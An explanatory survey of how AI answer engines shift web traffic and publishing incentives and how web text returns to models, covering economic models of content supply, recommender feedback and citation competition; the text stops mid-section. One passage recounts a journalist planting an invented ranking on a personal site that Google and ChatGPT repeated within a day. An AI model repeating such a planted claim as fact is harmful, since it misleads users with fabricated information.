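# How AI answer engines change what is written on the web, and how that writing returns to AI models

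## The loop from question to web page to model

An answer engine is a search or chat product that writes an answer to a question from web pages, whereas an older search engine only lists links to them. Examples include Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries on its results page), Perplexity, and ChatGPT when it searches the web. These products depend on pages that people and companies publish, but they also change the reasons for publishing, because a reader who already has the answer may never open the page it came from. Some authors respond by publishing text that an AI model wrote. Answer engines then read that text, and AI companies collect it to train new models.

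### One question, three arrangements

Suppose someone asks an ordinary search engine how to descale a kettle. Google divides the work of its own engine into crawling, indexing and serving. A program called a crawler downloads pages, finding new ones mostly by following links from known pages. Other software analyses their text and images and stores the results in an index, a very large database. When a query comes in, the engine looks up matching pages and ranks them. The person sees a list of titles, visits two of the sites, and learns from one of them that citric acid works.

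A chatbot with no access to the web answers the same question using only a language model. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines such a model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, it assigns a likelihood to each word that could come next. Developers produce the model by pretraining. They gather an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and repeatedly adjust the model's billions of internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to the words that really follow. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. After that the numbers stay fixed, and the model has no file of kettle pages to consult. It writes "citric acid" because those words followed similar words in many of the collected pages. People loosely call this answering from memory. No site gets a visit, and nobody can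 easily tell which pages contributed to the answer.

An answer engine adds retrieval. When the user asks a question, it fetches documents and gives the model their text along with the question, so that the model can base its answer on them. Google's guide for website owners describes an extra step called query fan-out, in which the model writes several related searches. For the kettle, these might cover vinegar, citric acid and how often to descale in a hard-water area. The engine gathers pages for all of the searches, and the model writes one paragraph with links to some of the pages. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) stress that, unlike a plain chatbot, an answer engine links to its sources, although the user no longer has to visit them.

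A model can receive something different from what the author published. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put unguessable codes into web pages they controlled and asked commercial AI services about those pages, so each answer showed which copy of which page the service had used. None of the services read text that appears only when a page runs JavaScript. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused a copy fetched for one user to answer another user's question, so a kettle site's log may record one machine request for any number of answers.

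### Crawling in exchange for visits

Site owners let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them visitors. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, calls this an unwritten bargain. Its only written part was robots.txt, a 1994 file format in which a site lists what crawlers may fetch. The format has no means of enforcement, but the bargain held because search results showed little beyond a title, so users had to click through for the rest, as Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*. Belson and Rhea were writing for Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web and sells site owners tools to control crawlers.

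Cloudflare tracks the exchange with a crawl-to-refer ratio, which divides the number of HTML pages a platform's crawlers request by the number of visits that reach sites through links on that platform. According to Chowdhury, the ratio in mid-2026 was near 5 for Google, near 190 for Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and below 2,000 for Anthropic, whose ratio had been about 70,900 during one week of June 2025. Visits from native apps often don't identify their source, which inflates the ratio by an unknown amount. The crawl count also combines pages fetched to train a model, which was never going to produce a visit, with pages fetched to answer somebody's question. A ratio of 1,000 is therefore good evidence of heavy copying, but it doesn't show that a site has lost readers.

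Authors gain more from readers than advertising revenue. Search visits also bring publishers subscriptions, sales leads and purchases, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). Wikipedia is free and carries no advertising, but the foundation that hosts it expects to lose volunteers and donors as visits fall, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Wikipedia's editors usually start out as readers. Authors also learn from visits how many people saw their work, and Sadeddine and colleagues list the loss of that information alongside lost revenue.

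The best-known evidence on how much an audience matters to unpaid writers predates AI answers. When the Chinese authorities blocked Wikipedia in mainland China, contributors to the Chinese edition who lived elsewhere could still edit. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, and attributed the fall to the loss of social rewards from writing for a large group. Economic theory about voluntary contributions had suggested that they would do more, since fewer others were left to do the work. The block removed fellow editors along with readers, so the figure does not isolate the effect of losing readers, but it does suggest that an audience matters to unpaid writers.

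### The four links

The loop has four steps: attention shifts, incentives change, the mix of published text changes, and that text returns to AI systems. No step automatically follows from the one before, and the loop stops if any of them fails to happen.

AI summaries usually draw readers away from the source, but they can also send readers to it. Zhang and colleagues separate a replacement effect, where the summary satisfies the user, from a discovery effect, where the summary brings up a discussion that the user then wants to read in full. "What is the capital of France?" is an example of replacement, and "What is it like to live in Paris?" is an example of discovery. A question about descaling a kettle is closer to the first. Not every lost reader goes to an AI product. Pew Research Center notes that human views of Wikipedia were down by roughly 8% in 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation attributed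 the drop to AI, but a writer in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, thinks the deeper cause is younger people scrolling through fragments instead of searching, with AI speeding up the change.

Fewer visits change which pages are worth publishing. The owner of a kettle-care site could stop updating it, put it behind a subscription, block crawlers, or rewrite it so that answer engines cite it more often, a practice called generative engine optimization. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, another Cloudflare publication, that publishers increasingly write for AI systems as well as human readers. Google tells site owners that such rewriting is unnecessary and advises them to write from first-hand experience, because a page of common tips "could originate from anyone". But Google has a stake in what people publish, and tests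 are needed to establish what its ranking systems reward.

When enough authors respond, the kinds of pages on the web change, and so does the share written by machines. But generating an article about kettles costs almost nothing, and would even if every search engine still showed a plain list of links. A rise in machine-written pages is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that answer engines caused it.

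### Two ways back, at different speeds

*Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) describes two ways published text returns to AI systems. A developer can add a page to a model's training data, or the model can retrieve the page when it answers a question. OpenAI runs a separate program for each. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, while OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and a site can allow one and block the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when a user's question requires it. OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply to these requests because a person started them. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, and its guide says that its generative models use crawlable pages both "to learn patterns" and to ground their answers.

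The retrieval route is fast. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain, interviewed in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, posted an article ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. The article was on a little-visited personal site and based the ranking on an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked. Changes to an existing page take a similar time to appear. Chen and colleagues found that answers could reflect the old version for about 30 minutes to a day or more, because the services reuse stored copies.

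Training takes months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* specification page lists January 2026 as the end of the model's training data and June 9, 2026 as its release date. A kettle page published in February 2026 could not have affected that model's parameters, only those of a successor, although the model could have read the page through a search tool on the day it appeared. The effects of training are also hard to reverse. Anthropic will keep Fable 5 in service until at least June 9, 2027, so an error the model absorbed from a page in January 2026 could still affect answers seventeen months later, long after the page's author had corrected it. A single page can also have more effect through search than through training. Germain needed only one article, whereas in pretraining one page sits among billions and usually changes the model very little, so repetition across many pages matters more.

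Each route becomes a loop when the text that returns to an AI model was written by one. In the retrieval loop, which requires no retraining, someone publishes an AI-written kettle guide, an answer engine fetches it, and the next person who asks for help writing a kettle guide gets an answer based partly on the earlier one. In the training loop, the guide enters the training data for a later model, whose users publish more guides. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) points out that most work on model collapse, the loss of diversity or accuracy in models that learn from model output, concerns the training loop. The paper instead studies the retrieval stage.

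### Fewer authors, or fewer things said

People who worry about this loop tend to conflate two fears. One is that humans will stop writing web pages, and the other is that web pages will come to contain the same few ideas, whoever writes them.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, models the fear about supply. Publishers depend on visits, and as an answer engine captures more of each page's value, some publishers block its crawler, the rest earn less and write less, and production shifts towards material that dates quickly. The model tracks the volume, average quality and lifetime of the web content that crawlers can reach, but not whether the surviving pages agree with one another. *RAG Collapse* (2026) examines the fear about sameness. A language model answers a question from a set of reference pages, a second step turns some of its answers into online articles, and those articles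 replace the original references or join them for the next round. The setup includes no publishers, so any narrowing comes from reusing the language model's own output.

The supply of human writing can fall without the writing becoming more alike, and vice versa. If half the people who write about kettles stopped, and the rest still disagreed about vinegar, there would be less writing but the range of advice might survive. If they all kept writing but consulted the same answer engine first, there would be as many human authors and pages as before, but they would all recommend vinegar. Paying authors could help with the loss of supply but would do little about the sameness. The obvious place to look for a remedy for sameness is how engines choose their sources.

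Sameness is also harder to notice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden risks in AI systems, warns that retrieved sources may become less varied with no immediate drop in the accuracy of answers. If vinegar works, answers drawn from a hundred pages copied from one another will be as accurate as answers drawn from a hundred independent ones. The difference appears when the shared claim is wrong and no independent page is left to contradict it. The two processes can also reinforce each other, since machine text makes up a larger share of what remains when human authors leave.

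### What each kind of study can show

Nobody has yet followed text around all four links, so the evidence comes in pieces, from quite different kinds of work.

In Peyronnet's formal model, new pages arrive more slowly and old pages lose value faster as the engine takes more. Given the model's assumptions, it is a theorem that these two rates cross exactly once, and that beyond the crossing the crawlable web shrinks towards nothing. Where the real web stands relative to that crossing has to be measured.

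Traffic records and field experiments measure how attention moves, but it is hard to know what would have happened anyway. A common remedy, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Reddit, using sexually explicit communities as the unaffected group because Google keeps them out of AI Overviews but still lists them in ordinary results. Daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to this group. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. It also covers only one site and measures comments rather than visits.

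Surveys of the web estimate how many pages machines wrote, usually with detection software that makes mistakes. These counts don't show why anyone published the pages or whether anyone reads them.

Laboratory tests can show why an engine picks one text over another, because the researcher can change one feature and keep the rest the same. Simulations let such choices accumulate over many rounds, but they simplify the world. In *CHASE* (2026), for example, creators adapt their pages for 20 rounds to an AI ranker that never changes, whereas a real search company would probably have changed its ranking well before then.

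Researchers study the training loop through retraining experiments, much as they study retrieval through simulations. They train a model on a chosen blend of human and machine text and see what it loses. The result holds only for that blend, which is often much more extreme than any a developer would use. Researchers can use records of real training data to find how much machine text got past a developer's filters, but measuring its effect on the model would require retraining the model without that text.

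## Economic models: when lost visits shrink the supply of pages

Peyronnet treats the loss of visits as a shared-resource problem, like overfishing. The crawlable web is a stock that publishers renew, that shrinks as pages age, and that any engine can use without paying for its upkeep. Unlike catching a fish, copying a page does not reduce the stock, so all the harm in the model comes from how publishers respond to losing visits.

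Peyronnet describes the engine with a single number, the extraction rate e, which is the fraction of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit back. An engine with e = 0 is an ordinary search engine, while one with e = 1 answers everything itself and sends no visits. Because e combines the visits an answer replaces, the value the engine keeps and the pressure publishers feel, a measured 15% fall in visits does not mean that e is 0.15.

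### Why the best publishers leave first

Each publisher in the model has a quality θ between 0 and 1 and chooses whether to let the engine's crawler in. A publisher that lets it in earns r(1−e)θ, where r is the revenue per unit of quality from search visits if the engine kept none of them. A publisher that blocks it earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the revenue per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and a direct audience, and κ is a fixed cost of blocking, the same for every publisher. Peyronnet assumes that κ is smaller than ω and ω is smaller than r, so full search traffic earns more than the alternatives.

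Suppose, for illustration, that r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.2, and that the engine takes e = 0.65. The best possible publisher (θ = 1) earns 0.35 by staying open and 0.40 by blocking, so it blocks. A middling publisher (θ = 0.5) earns 0.175 by staying open and 0.10 by blocking, so it stays open. The best publishers block first because income from subscriptions and licences grows with quality, while the cost of blocking does not.

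No publisher blocks until e passes 1 − (ω − κ)/r, which is 0.6 with these numbers. The alternatives pay more per unit of quality once e passes 0.4, but until 0.6 the difference is too small to cover the fixed cost. Above 0.6, only publishers with quality up to κ/(ω − r(1−e)) stay open to crawlers, and at e = 1 only the bottom third of the quality range does. The model therefore predicts that as e rises, there is no blocking at first, and then the highest-quality publishers block before the others. Peyronnet cites surveys in which popular sites restrict AI crawlers more often than other sites do. This is consistent with the prediction, although popularity is only a rough measure of quality.

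### Renewal against decay

Publishers that stay open produce new pages in proportion to what they earn. Peyronnet writes the renewal rate as n(e) = πr(1−e)μ(e), where π is the amount of content produced per unit of revenue and μ(e) is the share of publishers still open multiplied by their average quality. A higher e lowers renewal because each open publisher earns less and the best ones have closed.

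Meanwhile existing content loses value at a rate λ(e) = λ(0) + δe. This rate rises with e because of publishers' shift to short-lived material, since an engine can most easily replace pages that stay useful for years. If N is the volume of usable content and K is the most that readers' attention and the supply of topics can support, then volume changes at the rate

dN/dt = n(e) · N · (1 − N/K) − λ(e) · N

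The term in brackets slows renewal as the web fills up. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the volume at which the web settles, K(1 − λ/n). If the decay rate is 80% of the renewal rate, the web settles at 20% of capacity. If the decay rate equals or exceeds the renewal rate, volume falls towards zero. Peyronnet uses e* for the extraction rate at which the two are equal.

The remaining assumptions in the illustrative example are that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, π = 1 and decay is 0.1 + 0.1e. While every publisher is open, average quality is 0.5 and the renewal rate is 0.5(1−e).

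| Extraction rate e | Renewal rate | Decay rate | Steady volume (% of capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20 |
| about 0.617 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The decline speeds up sharply when e reaches 0.6, because publishers start blocking. Capacity falls by 20 points as e rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then loses the remaining 20 by 0.617. At that point only the top 8% of publishers have left, but they accounted for about 15% of the revenue that paid for new pages. If publishers could not block, the web in this example would survive until e reached 0.667.

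At e = 0.7, volume would eventually halve about every seven units of time, or every seven years if the rates are annual. Volume that "dies out" in these equations never quite reaches zero, so lowering e would let it grow back. Real authors who have closed a site and found other work may not return so readily.

### Impatient companies and crowded markets

Peyronnet first considers a short-sighted company that runs the engine to maximise the quality of today's answers, measured as e times the average quality of open publishers. Average quality doesn't change until publishers start blocking, so the company always raises e to at least the blocking threshold. In the example, it stops exactly there, at 0.6. A patient company, which counts the effect on volume, would choose about 0.42. That would preserve half the web's capacity and, in the long run, deliver nearly 80% more value through the engine's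 answers.

In the example, the web narrowly survives the short-sighted company's choice of e = 0.6. If π falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the same revenue pays for fewer pages, the web dies out above e = 0.56. The company still chooses 0.6 because the danger isn't visible in the quality of today's answers.

Competition makes matters worse, even among patient companies. When several engines share the users, each bears the whole loss from holding back but gets only a fraction of the benefit. In the example, two engines settle at e = 0.50 and five at about 0.58, with roughly a quarter of capacity left. Under an extra assumption about how fast the web's value falls, Peyronnet proves that adding engines pushes the rate towards e* and the engines' combined gain towards zero. If the companies are short-sighted and numerous enough, each one's best move is e = 1 whatever the others do, and the web dies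 out.

Users don't discourage a company from raising e. Peyronnet assumes that, for any given state of the web, they prefer more direct answers. The rate that would serve them best over the long run is no higher than the rate a single patient company would choose, and lower in most cases, because users also lose visits that had some value to them. But their satisfaction at any moment rises with e, even past the point of extinction, so a company that tunes its engine to user satisfaction would see encouraging numbers throughout the decline.

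Peyronnet lists seven remedies. A company could guarantee sources a minimum number of visits or hold back part of each answer, both of which directly lower e. It could pay for each crawl, for new content, or for each source's contribution to an answer. Publishers could bargain as a group, and regulators could make machine-readable terms of use legally binding. Peyronnet thinks payment needs to be combined with lower extraction, because with payment alone each company still gains by taking more than its rivals. Lowering the cost of blocking, κ, doesn't solve the problem either, since halving it in the example makes the first departures happen at e = 0.5 instead of e = 0.6.

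### Accurate answers and missing signals

Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, argues that costly information on the open web can become "subcritical", meaning that it no longer brings in enough to reproduce itself, even when content is truthful, answers are accurate and users are rational.

Suppose testing six kettle descalers costs $300 a year and the page of results earns $400 from visitors. An answer engine reports the results correctly to 60% of those visitors, who then have no reason to open the page. The page now earns only $160, so the next test doesn't happen. The users were right to take the quick answer, but the AI company doesn't bear the full loss when testing stops, so it sends too few visitors back to the page. The accuracy of an answer engine today is therefore poor evidence of how much information will be published in the future, especially information that is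 expensive to collect.

Chan also accounts for the information about sources that search engines lose when people stop visiting pages. Peyronnet's model has no such loss, because everyone in it can see a publisher's quality. A search engine judges a page partly by whether people open it and whether they go back to try another result. When people read an AI answer instead of visiting pages, conventional search loses that evidence and gets worse. More people then turn to AI answers, which removes still more evidence. This cycle can continue even if every publisher stays in business.

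Chan therefore proposes remedies meant to replace lost measurement as well as lost revenue: royalties to make up for missing visitors, audited records of where information came from, audits of human information, and special compensation for "keystone" topics. A royalty alone would pay for the descaler test but would not help a search engine distinguish the tester from an imitator.

### The originality penalty

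Writers might also replace the lost income by selling their work to AI companies as training data. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) find in *Market Design for AI* that this market discourages original writers most, even when companies must buy everything they train on.

In the model, each creator supplies an estimate of the best answer to a question. The estimate contains the creator's own error, which the creator can reduce with effort, and a share of a common error, such as a fashion or prejudice. Original creators absorb almost none of the common error, while imitators absorb a lot. A single AI company sets prices, buys the estimates and combines them. It earns more when the combined estimate is more precise.

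Effort h costs an original creator ch²/2, so one more unit costs ch, and each unit adds one unit of precision. The best effort level for society is h = 1/c, where ch = 1. The company has to pay ch for every unit, so its total bill is ch², which grows by 2ch with each extra unit. It therefore stops buying at h = 1/(2c), half the best level for society.

In a large crowd of equally imitative creators, effort falls only to about 79% of the level that would be best for society. That level is already low for each creator because their work overlaps so much, and if the company reduced effort further, it would lose more in precision than it saved. Dai and colleagues call the gap between this 79% and the 50% for original writers the originality penalty. The term means that original writers fall further below their best level of effort, not that they receive a lower price than imitators. The shortfall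 comes from the buyer's market power, so real competition for data should shrink it.

A second version of the model runs over time and links the supply of work to how similar that work is. As the AI model gets better, ordinary creators rely on it more, so they share more of its errors. Their extra work becomes nearly worthless as training data, the market price stays low, and original creators leave. After that, no amount of ordinary work can raise the AI model's precision above a fixed ceiling. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision".

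Despite its name, the ceiling is only partly due to AI. With the remaining parameters set to 1, the formula gives a ceiling of 1 even if creators never use AI, because adding more estimates that share an error can't cancel the error. Reliance on AI lowers the ceiling to about 0.62. The departure of original creators also depends on the company paying one price for all data, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a company able to recognise and reward originality could keep them. They propose an intermediary, similar to the societies that collect music royalties, which would bargain for all creators and pay each according to contribution. The proof that this works assumes full information about creators.

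*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells AI-generated content next to creators' work and earns more on the AI content. The platform sells as much AI content as it can without driving creators away, so a payment that keeps them willing to stay may let it sell more.

### How much depends on visits

Peyronnet's extinction result depends on visits being the only source of money for new pages. The proof uses the fact that renewal is zero at e = 1, so if there is any decay, a high enough e leads to extinction. Peyronnet mentions newsletters, donations and direct visits, and correctly notes that they don't affect a publisher's decision to block if they bring in the same income either way. But that income can still fund new pages, and the renewal equation leaves it out.

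Suppose some authors in the example keep writing regardless of search traffic and never block crawlers. If they supply renewal at a rate above 0.2 (two-fifths of the total at e = 0), the web still shrinks as e rises, but it no longer dies out at any value of e.

Publishers' accounts suggest that income is only loosely related to visits. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) cites figures for hundreds of sites from Piano, which sells software to publishers. In 2025, search traffic fell by 36%, total audience by 9% and revenue by 16%. A model in which revenue falls in proportion to search traffic would predict more than twice that loss in revenue. But revenue fell by more than total audience, which could mean that search visitors are worth more than average, though something else may have reduced revenue that year.

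The assumption about decay is weaker still, because Peyronnet applies the faster decay to pages that already exist. Publishers may well shift towards material that dates quickly, but an old guide to descaling doesn't go out of date sooner because its publisher has moved into live news. Holding decay at 0.1 in the example raises the volume at e = 0.5 from 40% to 60% of capacity. The extinction point moves less, from about 0.617 to 0.661, because the departure of the best publishers still reduces renewal.

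### Easy questions for the AI, hard ones for people

Programmers answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow without pay, so visits to the site don't finance the answers. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, models this kind of question-and-answer site and reaches the opposite conclusion from Peyronnet.

Contributors in this model want questions answered, no matter who answers them, so each is tempted to wait for someone else to do it. A contributor who sees a question answers it only if the effort required is below some cutoff. When an AI trained on the site answers the easy questions immediately, users post only the ones it can't answer. The next contributor is then less likely to answer a posted question than before, so waiting is less attractive and each contributor becomes willing to answer harder questions. Together, the AI and the contributors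 answer a wider range of questions than the contributors did alone.

In Gans's model, covering "more ground" comes with less human writing. For example, if costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, contributors value an answer at 0.8 and discount each round of delay by a tenth, and a personal reward just offsets the common cost of answering, then contributors accept costs up to about 0.25 without AI. If the AI handles everything below 0.2, they accept costs up to about 0.35, but the chance that a given contributor answers a posted question falls from 25% to 15%. That chance falls whatever numbers are used, because people take harder questions only when they expect less help from others. The model therefore predicts fewer but more difficult answers, which could still be better training data.

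Gans acknowledges that a site funded by advertising might lose so much revenue that it couldn't cover its fixed costs, leaving contributors nowhere to write. Contributors might also find writing less rewarding if fewer people were there to thank them. Chinese Wikipedia editors wrote less after the block removed much of their audience, which suggests that this second concern is serious.

The good outcome also requires users to bring the leftover questions back to people. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024), users instead choose the forum or the AI each round based on how useful they find each, and the AI goes out of date between training runs. Users who move to the AI stop producing the fresh data it needs, and in the long run both the AI and the forum can get worse. The title refers to a road network in which adding a road slows everyone down. *Selective Response Strategies for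 GenAI* (2025) considers an AI company that leaves some questions unanswered so that the forum keeps producing data. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the company sends the forum the questions its model would learn most from, but those are often different from the questions forum members like to answer.

Even when the questions are delivered, someone has to know enough to answer them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu et al., 2026) models people whose efforts to learn maintain a common stock of general knowledge. AI advice tailored to each person's situation replaces some of that effort. If effort responds strongly enough to the advice and the advice becomes accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes, although everyone still gets good personal advice. Gans takes the supply of capable contributors as given, which may be reasonable for a few years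 but is harder to defend over a generation.

### Cheaper pages

None of Peyronnet's parameters improves over time, although AI has made writing much cheaper. Halving the cost of a page doubles π. In the illustrative example, this raises volume at e = 0.5 from 40% to 70% of capacity. The extinction point moves only from 0.617 to about 0.677, because the best publishers still leave even when pages are cheaper to produce.

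Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, focuses on cheaper production. Creators publish if the income they expect from readers covers a fixed cost. AI cuts that cost by a fraction η but also draws readers away, leaving websites with a share 1/(1+φ) of users, where φ is the strength of the AI's draw. The new supply equals the old supply divided by (1−η)(1+φ), so supply grows when the cost falls by a larger percentage than the percentage of users the AI takes. If the AI takes half of all users, for example, the cost has to fall by more than half for supply to grow.

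The quality of what people read, by contrast, declines when AI is weak, because cheaper entry mostly brings in poor pages. When AI is strong enough, it combines so many pages so well that users end up better informed than without it. This is nearly the reverse of the result in Acemoglu et al., where high accuracy does the damage. Krasowski assumes that every additional source improves the AI's answer, however poor the source, and admits that this may not be accurate. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) also has a collapse followed by a recovery, with AI taking the cheap end of the market and people moving to a premium niche.

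Nobody has calibrated the models of Peyronnet, Dai and colleagues, Gans or Krasowski to measured data. Peyronnet chose the values in the paper's numerical example so that blocking would start before extinction. Krasowski plans to estimate the demand side from browsing records of more than 2,500 people but has not yet done so. Traffic studies supply only one of the missing numbers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, for instance, measures lost visits to Wikipedia but does not estimate the longer-run effect on what people write.

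The cost saving from AI is probably the most useful thing to measure next, and it can't be the same for every page. A language model can write a general guide to descaling kettles for almost nothing, but anyone comparing six descalers still has to buy them and run the tests. Suppose AI takes half the readers of each kind of page, and cuts costs by 90% for the general guide and 20% for the test. If the two are separate markets, Krasowski's formula gives five times as many general guides and 37.5% fewer tests.

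## Models of authors who write to be ranked or cited

Peyronnet and Krasowski model how many pages authors publish. Other theorists assume a fixed number of authors and study what they write when software decides who will see it. Most of this work concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose videos on YouTube or songs on Spotify. Researchers had studied these systems for years before answer engines appeared.

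### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

A recommender learns what people like from what they click, but people mostly click what the recommender has put in front of them. If it puts one kettle video at the top of everybody's list, many people watch the video only because of its position. The recommender counts those views as evidence of taste, and the video stays at the top. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this feedback, which let them compare the recommendations with each user's true tastes.

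Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. Each user picked one item per step, based partly on a rough idea of its value and partly on its place in the list. Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had complete information about everybody's tastes. They measured sameness by taking pairs of similar users and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen.

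When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then gradually returned to the level of overlap under the ideal recommender. Some overlap is expected even under the ideal, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things. When the recommenders retrained at every step, all four pushed the overlap above that level, and it kept growing without making users more satisfied with their choices. The users who got the least value also tended to be those whose choices had become most like a neighbour's. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data made choices less alike and raised users' satisfaction.

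Producers in this simulation don't respond to demand, so the narrowing affects only what people consume. Chaney and colleagues mention that real producers might respond, which would change which items are available.

### Creators who compete for exposure

Two groups modelled that response in 2022. Both represent each user and each piece of content as a vector, a list of numbers. They score a match by the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the results. Suppose the first number stands for cleaning and the second for repairs. For a user at (0.9, 0.1), an article purely about cleaning, at (1, 0), scores 0.9, and a mixed article, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.62.

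*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) represents each piece of content as a vector of fixed length, so creators choose only its direction, which stands for its mix of subjects. A temperature setting controls how strongly the system favours the highest-scoring content. At a high temperature, the system spreads exposure almost evenly, and creators cluster around the average user's tastes. At a low temperature, creators look for niches, or keep changing their content because no stable arrangement exists.

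Showing people a wider range of items can lead creators to make more similar work, even though it might seem to help unusual work. A niche article does well only if the system reliably shows it to the few people who want it. If the system often shows it to others instead, an article that everybody finds acceptable does better. When Hron and colleagues ran the game on user profiles learned from real film and music data, simulated creators made similar items at high temperatures, where recommendations are more random, and more varied items at low ones.

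In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), creators also choose quality, represented by the length of the content's vector. Content of length q costs q^β to make, and the system shows each user the item with the highest score. Suppose half the users care only about cleaning and half only about repairs. An article worth 1 to both groups needs a length of √2, so it costs 2^(β/2). Two specialist articles, each worth 1 to its own group, cost 2 in total. The general article is therefore cheaper than the specialist pair if β is below 2 and more expensive if β is above 2.

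For two equal groups whose tastes are an angle θ apart, the threshold is 2/(1 − cos θ), or 2 at 90 degrees and 4 at 60 degrees. It does not depend on the number of creators. Up to the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same kind of content. Above it, creators specialise in every equilibrium of the type studied. Specialists can earn a profit because they face less competition, whereas creators who all make the same kind of content compete their profits away. If a language model lets one writer cover both cleaning and repairs for little more than the cost of covering either, the effect would be like lowering β, which favours creators making the same kind of content.

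### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such feedback. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, but in performative prediction the distribution D(θ) depends on which model θ is in use.

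Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin can be adapted to search. Suppose a search engine predicts the share p of readers who will choose page A over page B, and gives A more prominence when p is higher, so that the true share is 0.6 + 0.2p. If the engine first predicts 0.5, the true share is 0.70. After retraining, it predicts 0.70 and the true share rises to 0.74. With further retraining, the prediction and the true share soon settle at 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model. The engine's developer would see perfectly accurate predictions, even though part of A's lead comes from the prominence the engine gives it.

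Predicting 0.83 instead of the stable prediction lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, because it pushes more readers towards A and so makes their choices easier to predict. An engine that minimises its long-run error therefore has an incentive to make its readers more alike.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond gently enough to changes in the model and the error measure has a suitable shape. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the first condition for "no-regret" learning algorithms, whose average performance catches up with that of the best fixed choice.

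Algorithms of this type can still weaken creators' incentive to do good work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023), creators who face standard no-regret algorithms put in less and less effort over time. The algorithms learn in ever smaller steps, so a good video made today hardly changes future recommendations, but its creator bears the production cost now. If that cost rises with the square of quality, the upper limit on quality under one of these algorithms at step 10,000 is about a tenth of the limit at step 100. Algorithms designed to penalise poor work can keep effort up.

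In *Performative Recommendation*, Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023) model a recommender that is retrained while creators edit their items to get higher scores. Platforms usually deal with sameness by re-ranking, which moves near-duplicates down the list. Eilat and Rosenfeld note that this diversifies what people see without changing the items themselves. They instead trained the recommender to anticipate edits and avoid rewarding sameness. In tests with real Yelp restaurant data and simulated edits, this made the items more varied. An answer engine that just picks varied sources would help today's reader but might do little to make the pages themselves more varied.

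The basic theory of performative prediction also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. This assumption fits a bank's data better than the web's, because pages written for last year's search engine are still online.

### Competing for citations in an answer

An answer engine complicates these games because the pages competing for citations also help determine the answer. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model this with documents as points in space. Publisher i starts with an original document x_i⁰, publishes a possibly edited version x_i, and receives

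u_i = r_i − λ · d(x_i, x_i⁰)

where r_i is the publisher's share of the citations, d is squared distance (divided by the number of dimensions) and λ is the cost of drifting from the original text. That cost covers more than labour, because a publisher who edits for the engine may no longer be saying what it wanted to say. The engine's answer is

y = α · (average of the documents used) + (1 − α) · z

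where z is what the language model would say without the documents and α is the weight it gives them. Documents closer to the answer earn more citations. Citation shares always add up to 1, so editing can't benefit the publishers as a group.

Dekel and colleagues compare three citation rules. Winner-takes-all gives the whole share to the closest document. Softmax gives closer documents larger shares, and a setting, β, controls how much closeness counts. The linear rule starts with equal shares, then adjusts each publisher's share in proportion to how much closer or further its document is than the others' on average. Publishers take turns making any edit that raises their payoff by at least some small amount.

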